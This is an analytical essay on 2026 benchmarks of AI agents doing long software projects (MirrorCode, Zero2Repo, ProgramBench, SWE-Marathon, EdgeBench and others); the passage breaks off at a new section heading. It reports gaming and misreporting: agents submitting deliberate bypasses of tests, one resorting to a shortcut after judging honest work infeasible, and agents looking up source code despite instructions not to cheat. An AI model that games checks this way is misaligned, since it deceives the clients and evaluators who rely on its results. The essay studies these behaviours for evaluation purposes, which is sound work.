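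METR concedes much of this. It reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. It also says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve dealing with other people and are not scored automatically.

Marcus calls the premise of the graph flawed because it uses the time a person needs to measure how difficult a task is for a machine. GPT-5 succeeds at some tasks and fails at others of similar length, which supports him, at least for individual tasks. METR replies that it measures only coherent pieces of work that nobody could easily divide, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as one-hour tasks. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem and the agent has to remember what it has already tried.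 That is close to the integration stage of a real project, so the growth in horizons is better evidence for the generalist view than a rising score on short questions would be.

Critics also ask why METR does not report the horizon at 99% success, which would be closer to the reliability an unsupervised contractor needs. METR answers that measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects stricter ones to do the same. Even if they do, they will be much shorter. In the chart that Naam reproduces, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is 4 hours.

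Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the estimates cannot show whether an agent could design a footbridge. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential growth in horizons, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

METR has begun to measure long work in other ways. In July 2026 it proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is cheaper than a person, and above it more expensive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest has a clear score and no fixed end, so it tests whether an agent can keep finding useful things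 to do. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each one-percent gain in speed, but it stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and found horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5's apparent progress turned out to be noise.

For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a constrained version of the same contest and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. The November update looked more closely at work that no program can score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Yet METR now describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the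 bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

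## Tests that ask for a whole program from an exact specification

Researchers can also test weeks of work by taking an existing program, defining exactly how it behaves, and asking an agent to write one that behaves the same way. The agent starts with no code, and software can check the result however long the job took. Four tests from 2026 work this way. In one, GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of 17 projects, while in another, nine strong models of the time completed none of 200. Much of that difference seems to come from what the agent receives at the start, how long it works, and how strictly the testers mark the result.

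Earlier tests of this type also gave the agent much of the design. *Repo0* (2026) points out that agents in the Commit0 test fill in missing code within a fixed layout of files and functions, and that the specifications in NL2Repo-Bench describe how the original project organised its modules. The newer tests mostly leave the architecture to the agent.

### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode to find out how large a software project AI can complete on its own. In April, Rein (2026) announced it for METR in *MirrorCode* as "Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks".

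Its 25 targets are command-line programs, which a user operates by typing commands and reading the text that comes back. They include small Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, cryptography programs and interpreters for programming languages. Epoch AI describes the procedure, which runs roughly like this:

1. The agent receives the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access and cannot use other people's code libraries.
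2. It runs the original with any input it likes and studies the output.
3. It writes its own version in a programming language that the testers have chosen. A tool scores the current version against the visible tests whenever the agent asks.
4. The testers copy the code to a separate environment that does not contain the original, and run all the tests. On average, 34% of them are new to the agent. The output must match the original's exactly on every test.

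A program that secretly called the original or looked up stored answers to the visible tests would fail in the last step. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat in one trial, and none succeeded.

The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, while an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The paper reports in a footnote that the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one, which involved a rarely used command for changing dates. Under MirrorCode's rule, this is a near miss rather than a solution, though most biologists would accept the program.

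The estimated human time ranges from 80 to 680 hours, assuming 40-hour weeks, so the agent worked between 6 and 49 times as fast as a person would. Even 80 hours is five times the task length beyond which METR's January suite is no longer reliable.

The visible tests probably explain part of this. An agent that can run hundreds of them at any time learns about most of its mistakes soon after making them. If compaction drops an important detail, the next test run is likely to expose the loss.

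The job may also be easier to divide than its size suggests. Forty commands in 16,000 lines come to about 400 lines each, and an agent can write many of them one at a time. A commenter on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that the targets are essentially collections of standard functions with little architecture. Epoch AI maintains that an agent without the source code has to devise a structure for the entire program. The objection applies more to a toolkit like gotree than to an interpreter, where most features depend on one another. METR counts only work that is hard to divide, so by its rule gotree may be a shorter task than it looks. In the discussion under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a commenter who appears to work for METR cites MirrorCode as an attempt to get longer tasks for METR's suite, but says it proved less representative.

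The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that at the launch in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates unique identifiers, but none solved any of the large ones. Failed attempts typically passed 90% or more of the tests. Import AI (2026) quotes the developers as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

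Ten of the 25 programs are in the small group. If every program counted equally, an agent that rebuilt all ten would have 40% before it started on a medium one. The other 16 points of Opus 4.7's score would then amount to about four of the remaining fifteen programs. (Gemini's 32% means either that it failed on some small programs too or that the weights are different.)

MirrorCode's budgets are unusually large. Many software tests cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, but one attempt at one of the largest programs in MirrorCode cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days without human help. No model solved a large program, so this attempt presumably failed. It is evidence that a harness can keep an agent working for almost three weeks, but not that the agent can finish three weeks of work.

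More time did help on some programs. In April, Epoch AI reported that agents on the harder tasks were still making progress when they ran out of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. It predicted that Claude Opus 4.6 could plausibly rebuild Pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code, with a larger token budget. Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026) reproduces the announcement.

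Epoch AI now keeps a public leaderboard with different settings.

| | Results from June 2026 | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages the agent must write in | Six for small and medium programs | Two per program, usually Go and Ada |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except on large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

Leaderboard scores aren't directly comparable to the 56%, because dropping the small programs lowers a model's score and a tenfold budget may raise it. The 19-day attempt would exceed the new time limit.

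### Zero2Repo

Clients can seldom supply a working copy of the program they want. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a written specification instead. It consists of a product requirements document, which describes what the software must do, including boundary cases and errors, and an interface contract, which fixes the names and inputs of the functions and commands that the tests will call. The agent starts in an empty folder and chooses the architecture, algorithms and code organisation.

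One task is to write a library that reads configuration files. A program that uses the library must be able to choose how the library converts decimal numbers, without affecting whole numbers. The contract gives the exact names of the function and its argument. A hidden test supplies a converter for exact decimals and checks that 0.1 comes back as exactly 0.1, without the rounding error of binary arithmetic.

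Language models drafted the specifications and tests from 17 open-source projects, nine of them in Python. Before releasing a task, Yang and colleagues checked that an adapted copy of the original project passed every test and that deliberately broken versions failed. Agents had two hours per task and could not see the tests. A task counted as solved only if the agent's program passed every test.

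The table covers 12 of the 18 combinations of model and harness. The last column counts the solved tasks together with the near misses.

| Model | Harness | Total cost | Solved, of 17 | Passed at least 90% of tests, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | $81 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | $196 | 14 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | $81 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | $178 | 11 | 17 |
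| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | $59 | 10 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | OpenCode | $71 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | $16 | 9 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | OpenCode | $85 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenCode | $15 | 6 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | OpenCode | $26 | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | $85 | 5 | 13 |
| Step 5 Preview | OpenCode | $19 | 1 | 4 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra took 4 hours 13 minutes for all 17 tasks, or about 15 minutes each. It narrowly failed two of them, passing 505 of 507 tests on a library for another file format and 308 of 320 on a navigation filter, which estimates position from noisy sensors. It had well over an hour left on an average task, so it could have spent much longer checking its work against the specification before submitting.

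Astra solved 15 tasks in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and 12 in OpenCode, which is open source. But Opus 5.5 did better in OpenCode than in Claude Code, its own developer's harness. Neither result proves much about the harnesses, because each combination got only one run per task. Luck could explain Astra's whole gap, which comes from four tasks it solved only in Codex and one it solved only in OpenCode. If the harness made no difference and each of those five tasks were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur 37.5% of the time.

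### Strict and partial scoring

Each of the 18 combinations attempted all 17 tasks, for a total of 306 runs. Of these, 134 passed every hidden test, a solve rate of 43.8%. Another 95 passed at least 90% of the tests but not all of them. Counting those as successes would raise the total to 229 runs, or 74.8%.

The strict figure comes closer to measuring how often a client could accept the program without hiring a developer, which is what a supporter of the generalist view needs to know. The looser figure is more useful to someone who treats agents as tools. A developer who receives a program that passes 97% of its tests has probably saved a lot of time, because he can look for the remaining faults himself. The guesthouse owner can't do that, and the submission doesn't show which rule is missing.

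Partial scoring also hides differences among the best systems. Six combinations reach 17 out of 17 at the 90% mark, although they solved between 9 and 15 tasks under the strict rule. The strict rule, however, counts a near miss the same as a run that produced no result. Of the 172 unsuccessful runs, 51 never got a complete result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting anything. Qwen3.8 Max solved six tasks and got no result on the other eleven, while Kimi K3 solved five and came close on eight more, which would be much more useful to a developer taking over the unfinished work.

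A strict standard also becomes harder to meet as the number of tests grows. If an agent passes each of *n* tests with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, it passes all of them with probability

P = pⁿ

If test results were independent, an agent with a 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass all 388 tests in one Zero2Repo task 68% of the time, and a set of 770 tests 46% of the time. At 99% per test, it would pass all 770 about once in 2,300 attempts. Actual agents should do better than this, because one missing rule often causes several tests to fail together. Even so, two strict solve rates are comparable only if the sets of tests are about equally long and demanding.

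Nobody has yet measured how much repair the near misses need. In a later release, Yang and colleagues plan to trace the failed tests to their causes.

### ProgramBench and the value of visible tests

The figure of 770 is the median number of tests per task in *ProgramBench* (2026), a set of 200 tasks by Yang, Lieret and colleagues, mostly at Meta. *ProgramBench* also gives agents a program they can run but not read, with its documentation and no internet access. The original programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code and include the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent may write its version in any language.

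In May 2026 the group reported results for nine models, none of which solved a task. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. A few days later Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, reported that GPT-5.5 had solved one task at two settings, once in C and once in Python. These results predate Astra and Opus 5.5.

Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks in MirrorCode and none in ProgramBench within two months. Program size does not explain the gap, since the median program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree. Two differences in how the tests are set up probably explain more of it.

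MirrorCode's agents can see about two-thirds of the tests and run them whenever they like, whereas ProgramBench's agents see none. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can discover any behaviour a test expects by running the same command on the original program. They checked their tests and found none that used an undocumented option. That makes the tests fair in principle, but the agent still has to think of the right command and input. The agent that wrote the group's tests had an advantage, because it could read the source code and look for parts its tests had not yet covered.

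The agents in ProgramBench also did far less work. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls and $3.81 per task, compared with $251 on gotree. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls and 33 cents. The rules allowed 1,000 steps and six hours, so most agents apparently submitted their work well before reaching the limits. ProgramBench's zero therefore partly reflects how early agents stop, though stopping early doesn't excuse a faulty program.

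Yang and colleagues also found that the models tended to put everything into one large file with long functions, quite unlike the human originals. Hidden tests of behaviour cannot detect this, and it matters mainly to whoever has to maintain the program.

### Translating a program whose code is available

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) gives the agent more help than the other three tests do, because the agent can read the source code of the program it has to rewrite in another language. The agent translates 30 open-source programs into four new languages each, for a total of 120 tasks. It also translates ten more programs to Java from COBOL, an old language that many banks still depend on. The score is the average share of hidden tests passed.

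Five models scored within five points of one another at the end of October 2026:

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | $76 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.2% | $58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7% | $44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | $113 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.1% | $7 |

The ranking changes when only fully reproduced programs count, so a firm that wanted finished translations would have picked the wrong model if it had chosen by average score. According to Vals AI's commentary, which seems to predate the two models now at the top, only Claude Fable 5 had fully reproduced any of the 120 programs, and it had reproduced six. Fable 5 ranks tenth by average score, at 55%. Astra passed at least half of the tests on 89 tasks, compared with Fable 5's 73, but did not pass all of them on any task.

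Oddly, Astra completes nearly all of Zero2Repo's projects from a description but none of these, even with the full code available. One possible reason is that Zero2Repo's specifications cover the behaviour its tests check, because Yang, Shi and colleagues matched the two and repaired any gaps, whereas a translated program has to reproduce whatever the original does, including undocumented quirks. The tests may also be at fault. Vals AI has since replaced this version with one that has revised tests and a different harness.

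### How much the models already knew

Most of the programs in these tests are open source, and language models are trained on large amounts of public code, so a model's training data may include the original program. Researchers call this *data contamination*. An agent that can recall how gotree works has an easier task than one that must infer everything from the program's output.

Cutting off the internet prevents an agent from looking up the code. To see what happens without this restriction, Yang, Lieret and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges then read the record of each run. By majority vote, they flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks for three of the models, mostly for looking up the source code, and on 1% for the weakest model. The judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of the stronger models' tasks, so the true rates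 are uncertain.

Blocking access doesn't remove what a model has already memorised. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), which uses ProgramBench, instructs agents to work only from observed behaviour even if "you recognize what the executable is", but the finished code doesn't show whether an agent followed that instruction.

ProgramBench tried to make memory less useful by requiring agents to write in a different language from the original program's. Scores for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 dropped, as one would expect if they had relied on remembered code. But the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other models' scores hardly changed. These results are hard to interpret because the rule also pushed more agents towards Python, which may suit them better, and because a model could still translate code from memory.

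Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's target programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed on some with them. Epoch AI concludes that memory did not dominate the results, though it cannot rule out that memory contributed. That seems right, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. If the memorised programs are also the large and famous ones, agents could fail on them because of their size even if memory helped. Epoch AI has kept three of the 25 programs private, which prevents anyone from training on those tasks.

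For their first 11 tasks, Yang, Shi and colleagues instead chose long-established projects that models had very likely seen, to test whether agents could rebuild even those. They replaced the names of projects and authors with neutral ones, but a model can still recognise a project by its behaviour. Across all 18 combinations, agents succeeded in 100 of 198 runs on these projects (51%) and 34 of 108 on the six other tasks (31%). The gap is consistent with contamination, although the six may just be harder, since they include the navigation filter that no agent solved. Astra in Codex shows almost no gap, solving ten of the 11 and five of the six.

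Developers can also train models on this type of task without using the programs in the tests. *ProgramGym* (2026) covers how to produce training environments for agents that reproduce programs, and both Yang groups note that their methods can generate training material. A model trained heavily on such tasks might improve faster on these tests than on projects that begin with a vague request.

### What an exact specification removes

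In all four tests, someone had decided what the program should do before the agent started. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command. A manager is less reliable, though, because running the program always produces a definite result, while a manager may never have considered the question or may later change the answer.

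Those definite answers took people years to reach. The median project in ProgramBench is 7.9 years old and has 22 contributors, who have changed it 646 times. Many of the changes must have settled how to handle an unusual input or which features were worth having, and the agent benefits from all of them. Likewise, the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree covers only rebuilding it, not the time the original developers spent finding out which forty commands biologists needed.

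Language models wrote the requirements documents for Zero2Repo by working backwards from finished projects. Writing requirements for a program that doesn't exist yet is harder, because there is nothing to check them against.

Some real projects start from an exact specification. A bank that moves its payment system from COBOL to Java wants the new system to do what the old one did, and it can compare the two. For work like this, the strict scores are a fairly direct guide to what a firm could hand over to an AI system.

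The guesthouse owner has no such program to copy. Someone has to ask her whether a guest who cancels the night before gets the deposit back, and then someone can write the rule into a specification or a hidden test. An agent could score 17 out of 17 on Zero2Repo without asking any such questions.

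## Why long software projects fail

An agent that delivers a broken program after nine hours may have misread the task at the start, or it may have done sound work and run out of time. Both count as failures in the solve rate, so someone has to read the record of the run to find out what happened.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each of 20 software projects, for a total of 1,300 runs. Experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours per project, while the agents had between 2 and 10 hours. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

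Eight of the projects require the agent to reproduce existing software, such as a C compiler, and five require a working copy of a complete product, such as a spreadsheet or a payment service. Another five are machine-learning jobs, and two are optimisation problems. Most come with visible tests that the agent can run without limit, and all end with stricter hidden tests.

### Building a copy of Slack

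One project is to build a workplace chat service like Slack. The service runs on three servers that share one data store. Messages in each channel must be numbered consecutively, even when people post through different servers at the same time. If the testers kill one server, the other two must keep working. The servers may use Redis, a program that passes data between them quickly, but when the testers shut Redis down, new messages must still reach the other servers within five seconds. The service also needs a gateway for users of IRC, an older chat system.

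The hidden tests include 129 checks of the API (the interface that other programs use), 11 of the IRC gateway and 3 of what happens after a crash. A second AI agent then opens the service in a browser and works through a list of user tasks, such as signing up, finding a channel and writing a message. The project's score is the lower of the two results, so one run failed because new users could not get past the registration window, even though the server had passed its checks.

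An experienced developer has probably handled each of these requirements before. Satisfying them together is hard because a numbering scheme that works on one server has to keep working on three, and later without Redis.

Desai (2026), in a talk also called *SWE-Marathon*, reported a best result of 26%, for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 in Codex reached 12% at a much lower cost. Desai also described a long run in which GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spent 9.4 hours rewriting Next.js, a toolkit for building websites. It first read the code and sample sites, and its first full test run passed none of 325 tests. It then worked through one subsystem after another for hours, testing, finding a new fault and going back to the code.

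### How failed runs end

To classify the failures, Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read 746 failed runs on ten of the projects. They set aside 141 runs that crashed before the agent did anything and 79 that failed for unclear reasons. They then used a fixed rule to sort GPT-5.5's verdicts on the other 526 into five groups.

| Main reason | Runs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The submitted code does not work | 219 | 41.6% | A program misread the layout of its data; it ran on the default example and crashed on others |
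| Time ran out | 165 | 31.4% | After three hours, a tool for analysing Java code passed only 42.8% of the main tests |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4% | The agent gave up on part of a C compiler and tried to pass the tests without it |
| The agent stopped early | 40 | 7.6% | The agent submitted a C compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests |
| The agent checked its work badly | 21 | 4.0% | The agent's own tests showed 34,212 passes and no failures, but missed faults that the official tests caught |

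The largest group, "the code does not work", is the least informative because it describes the result of a mistake, not the mistake itself. Desai and colleagues found a more specific cause in three of the projects, where agents chose a wrong structure and had no time left to change it. GPT-5.5 also noted an incorrect assumption in 44% of the failed runs. Both findings fit Karpathy's complaint about wrong assumptions.

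The shares depend partly on the sorting rule. A run with any sign of cheating counts as reward hacking even if the agent also ran out of time, and timeouts come last in the order of precedence. Timeouts would probably make up a larger share under a different order. GPT-5.5 was the only judge, and it judged some of its own runs.

GPT-5.5 labelled 524 of the 526 failed runs (99.6%) as having some weakness in checking. This is weak evidence that poor checking caused the failures, because the label is close to true by definition. If a program fails a hidden test, the agent either had no test of its own for that fault or had one and submitted anyway. The analysis also covers only failed runs, so the successful agents may have checked their work just as badly. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a label that fits almost every run does little to distinguish between runs.

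Comparing systems on the same projects gives better evidence of causes, because the work is then about equally hard. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had the highest share of failures from bad checking, at 20%. GPT-5.5 in Codex had the highest share from stopping early, at 15%. Hard tasks alone don't explain such differences, so better training or a stricter harness might reduce these failures. For example, a harness could refuse a submission while visible tests still fail. That rule would have sent the C compiler back for more work, although the agent had little time left.

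### Faults in business software

The failure analysis leaves out all five product copies, including the Slack project. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) fills that gap with twelve new ones. Starting from an empty folder and a detailed specification, agents had to copy business products such as Calendly, which schedules appointments, and Shopify, which runs online shops. Eight models attempted each product three times, for 288 runs, all in the same open-source harness.

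Both tests come from companies that gain commercially if models appear to have a weakness their products can measure or help to fix. Mercor, which published the extension, sells evaluation work to AI developers, and Desai's employer, Abundant AI, builds training environments for them.

The extension's score is the average share of checks passed, so it isn't comparable to SWE-Marathon's solve rate. GPT-5.6 Sol led with 74%, followed by GPT-5.5 (73%), Grok 4.5 (67%) and Opus 4.8 (65%). The other four models scored between 27% and 42%.

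Every specification includes one requirement that is central to the product and hard to get right. For Calendly, it is offering correct times across time zones without double bookings. In 16 of 24 attempts at a Calendly clone, two people could book the same slot. In 22 of 24 attempts at a Shopify clone, two customers who checked out at the same moment could both buy the last item. The four leading models made 12 of the Shopify attempts, so at least 10 of their shops had this fault.

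An owner can easily miss such faults when accepting the work. If she tests the site alone, she will never see a double booking, because that takes two customers booking at once. She also wouldn't notice a fault like the one in 18 of 24 copies of the design tool Figma, which let one account open another's private workspace.

Chauhan and colleagues conclude that models reliably build the standard parts of a product and struggle with the part that makes it useful. Their main chart exaggerates the contrast because it compares the group of tests that agents handled best with the one they handled worst, which guarantees a gap. For Calendly, the two scores are 84% and 33%. The lowest scores for Zapier and HubSpot (0%) and Notion (2%) also match those products' scores on user interface tests, so some of these results may reflect unusable pages rather than faults in the core logic.

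The standard parts weren't especially reliable either. Across all models, agents passed 79% of the login tests but only 53% of the tests of creating, reading, changing and deleting records, barely more than the 50% they passed on simultaneous requests.

The page and the server often did not work together. GPT-5.5's copies of HubSpot, a customer database, passed about 85% of the server tests but only 14% of the browser checks, because users could not reach the features it had built. In software built by GPT-5.6 Sol, some actions appeared to succeed on the page even though the data behind it was wrong or had not changed.

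### Repetition and summaries

Agents in SWE-Marathon often repeated themselves. One made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the solve rate fell from 41.9% in the runs with the least repetition to 3.2% in those with the most. It also fell in Google's and Moonshot's harnesses, from about 10% to zero, but did not fall steadily in the other two main harnesses.

Repeating tool calls can make an agent run out of time. In Terminus 2, the open-source harness, 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call, compared with 4% in Claude Code. In one count, Terminus 2 also accounted for 63 of the 83 timeouts (76%), although it ran only 54% of all attempts. But some repetition is good practice, such as running the same tests after every change. An agent stuck on a hard problem is also likely to repeat itself and fail, even if the repetition does no harm.

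Compaction has an even worse record. In Terminus 2, none of the 71 scored runs that included a summary succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the runs without one. If the summarised runs had each had the same 8.9% chance, the probability of no success in 71 would be

(1 − 0.089)⁷¹ ≈ 0.0013

or about one in 750. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but difficulty is a plausible one. An agent that finishes a project quickly never reaches the context limit and so needs no summary. The limit also varied between the models in Terminus 2, from 197,000 tokens to a million. Models with a low limit need summaries sooner, and they may be weaker for other reasons.

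A fairer test keeps the model the same and varies when the harness summarises. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of long tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, compares Opus 4.8's performance with context windows of 200,000 and a million tokens. It found that the longer context helped the agent retain what it had learned. That makes it more likely that summarising does some harm of its own, though nobody has shown that it can cut a solve rate from 8.9% to zero.

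Long records also use many tokens. The median run in SWE-Marathon used 7.6 million tokens. Across all runs, the models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens, and most of the rest came from the harness resending the record with each request. Token use depends heavily on the harness. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex.

### Attempts to cheat

The agent took at least one step towards reward hacking in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs. In 132 runs (10.2%), it submitted a program with a deliberate bypass, and none of those runs earned credit. Desai and colleagues had built checks against cheating into the tests and had used other agents to search for loopholes before the release.

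GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, and Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. In a post about a later model, GLM-5.2, Desai reported that it looked for shortcuts in 3 of 100 runs and submitted none.

Cheating was the main reason for 15.4% of the classified failures, but many of those agents might have failed anyway. On a project outside that classification, an agent working on a new version of Kubernetes (a large program that manages other programs across many servers) turned to a shortcut only after concluding, about 25 steps in, that doing the job honestly was infeasible. Attempted exploits also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same project.

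The figure of zero covers only the bypasses the audit recognised. An unrecognised bypass would look like a legitimate success, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates of cheating as lower bounds. Their solve rates are still easier to interpret than METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended on how METR counted the runs with cheating. For clients, the more important figure is the 10.2% of submissions that contained a bypass, because few clients have tests that a team has spent months hardening against bypasses.

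### Longer limits and newer models

The time limits in SWE-Marathon are tight. The largest project would take an expert 400 hours, so even if it has the longest limit, 10 hours, the agent must work 40 times as fast as the expert. That is near the top of the estimated speed range for the agent that rebuilt gotree in MirrorCode, which had no time limit at its launch. SWE-Marathon also did not tell agents how long they had, which made it hard for them to decide when to stop adding features and start testing. Timeouts account for nearly a third of the classified failures, and some agents in the largest group of failures might have corrected a wrong choice with more time.

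Newer models have done better. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3, published the scores below alongside the model. The scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two models that did best on Zero2Repo.

| Model | SWE-Marathon | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 42.0 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.0 | 71.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.0 | 86.6 |
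| GPT-5.5 | 14.0 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.0 | 67.3 |

Opus 4.8 scores 40% in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, but Desai reported 26% for the same model. The 14-point difference must come from test conditions or chance. Seawork's *Kimi K3 for Coding (2026)* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, explains that K3 ran in Moonshot's own harness, while each other model's score is its best result across several harnesses. Tabbit's *Technical report offers many numbers, but cross-harness ranking is unsafe* (2026) adds that hardware and safeguards also differed.

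The top four scores are too close to rank the models with confidence. If Moonshot ran each project five times, as Desai and colleagues did, the standard error on a score of 40% is about 5 points. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot ranks K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The gap between GPT-5.5 (14%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (39%) is far larger than the standard error and probably reflects real progress. Even the best model in the table failed more than half the time.

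FrontierSWE, from the company Proximal, tests AI agents on open-ended technical jobs such as improving a compiler. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that the first agents averaged 11 hours per task and failed at almost all of them. Proximal later wrote, in a post reproduced on the website Backlist, that Fable 5 worked productively for close to 20 hours on many tasks and reached the top score on some. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a new version, released in September 2026, with 34 tasks and a limit of 20 hours each. One task is to rewrite Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in another language.

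In Moonshot's table, Fable 5 ranks first on FrontierSWE but fourth on SWE-Marathon. Scoring may explain some of the difference. Most unfinished projects score zero on SWE-Marathon, while FrontierSWE, at least in its new version, scores each attempt from 0 to 100%, so near misses earn credit.

### Whether agents keep improving

When runs are ranked by token use within each SWE-Marathon project, the lowest fifth succeeded 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. Agents that choose a good approach finish early, while those that choose a bad one keep going and end up in the high-token group, so this comparison doesn't show that extra work is useless.

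*EdgeBench* avoids this problem by following the score within each run. It has 134 tasks, 36 of them in systems and software engineering, and gives agents at least 12 hours for each. The agent can run its own tests and can also submit its work to a separate judge, which applies hidden checks and returns a score or a diagnosis. ByteDance ran five models three times on every task. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely followed the curve

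S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where *t* is the time spent, S_max is the score that the curve approaches in the long run, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that, and β sets how steeply it rises. Suppose that t_mid is 3 hours and β is 1. The agents then reach half of their ceiling after 3 hours, two-thirds after 6, 80% after 12 and 89% after 24. They keep improving, but each further gain takes longer.

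ByteDance explains the curve above by treating a task as a network of parts in which each finished part makes its unfinished neighbours easier. If *x* is the finished share and every part helps every other equally, progress per unit of logarithmic time is proportional to x(1 − x), and solving that equation gives the curve. Progress is slow at the start, when few finished parts exist to help, and at the end, when few parts remain. A compiler is a fair example, since hardly any of its tests can pass before it can read a program.

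Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores in the remaining hours to within one point on a 100-point scale. The same shape fitted runs of 72 hours, though only for two models on 18 tasks. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, so the exact formula matters less than the continued rise in scores.

The design favours a rising curve in two ways. The curve shows the best score so far, which cannot fall even if the agent later breaks its program. ByteDance also looked for tasks that rewarded gradual improvement and that no current agent could finish. Individual runs were far less smooth than the average, with long plateaus, sudden jumps and some losses.

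But agents that worked continuously did better than agents that started afresh several times, so they were carrying something useful from the early hours into the later ones. This is evidence against the idea that agents only get worse over long runs, and it supports the generalist view more than anything in SWE-Marathon does.

The judge probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. In EdgeBench, an agent can learn that its work fails a hidden check while there is still time to fix it. In SWE-Marathon, the hidden checks run only after the agent submits. An agent that overlooked double bookings may well fix the problem once a judge reports the failure, but on the guesthouse project someone would have to write that check and run it while the agent was still working.

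## Working in existing code and meeting reviewers' standards

After launch, the guesthouse owner will want changes. She may decide to sell gift vouchers, and whoever adds them must not disturb existing bookings. Most engineering is work of this kind. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews that put maintaining and extending existing software at up to 80% of all effort. An agent has to understand code it did not write, and the people responsible for that code can refuse a change even if it passes every test.

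### Fixing reported faults

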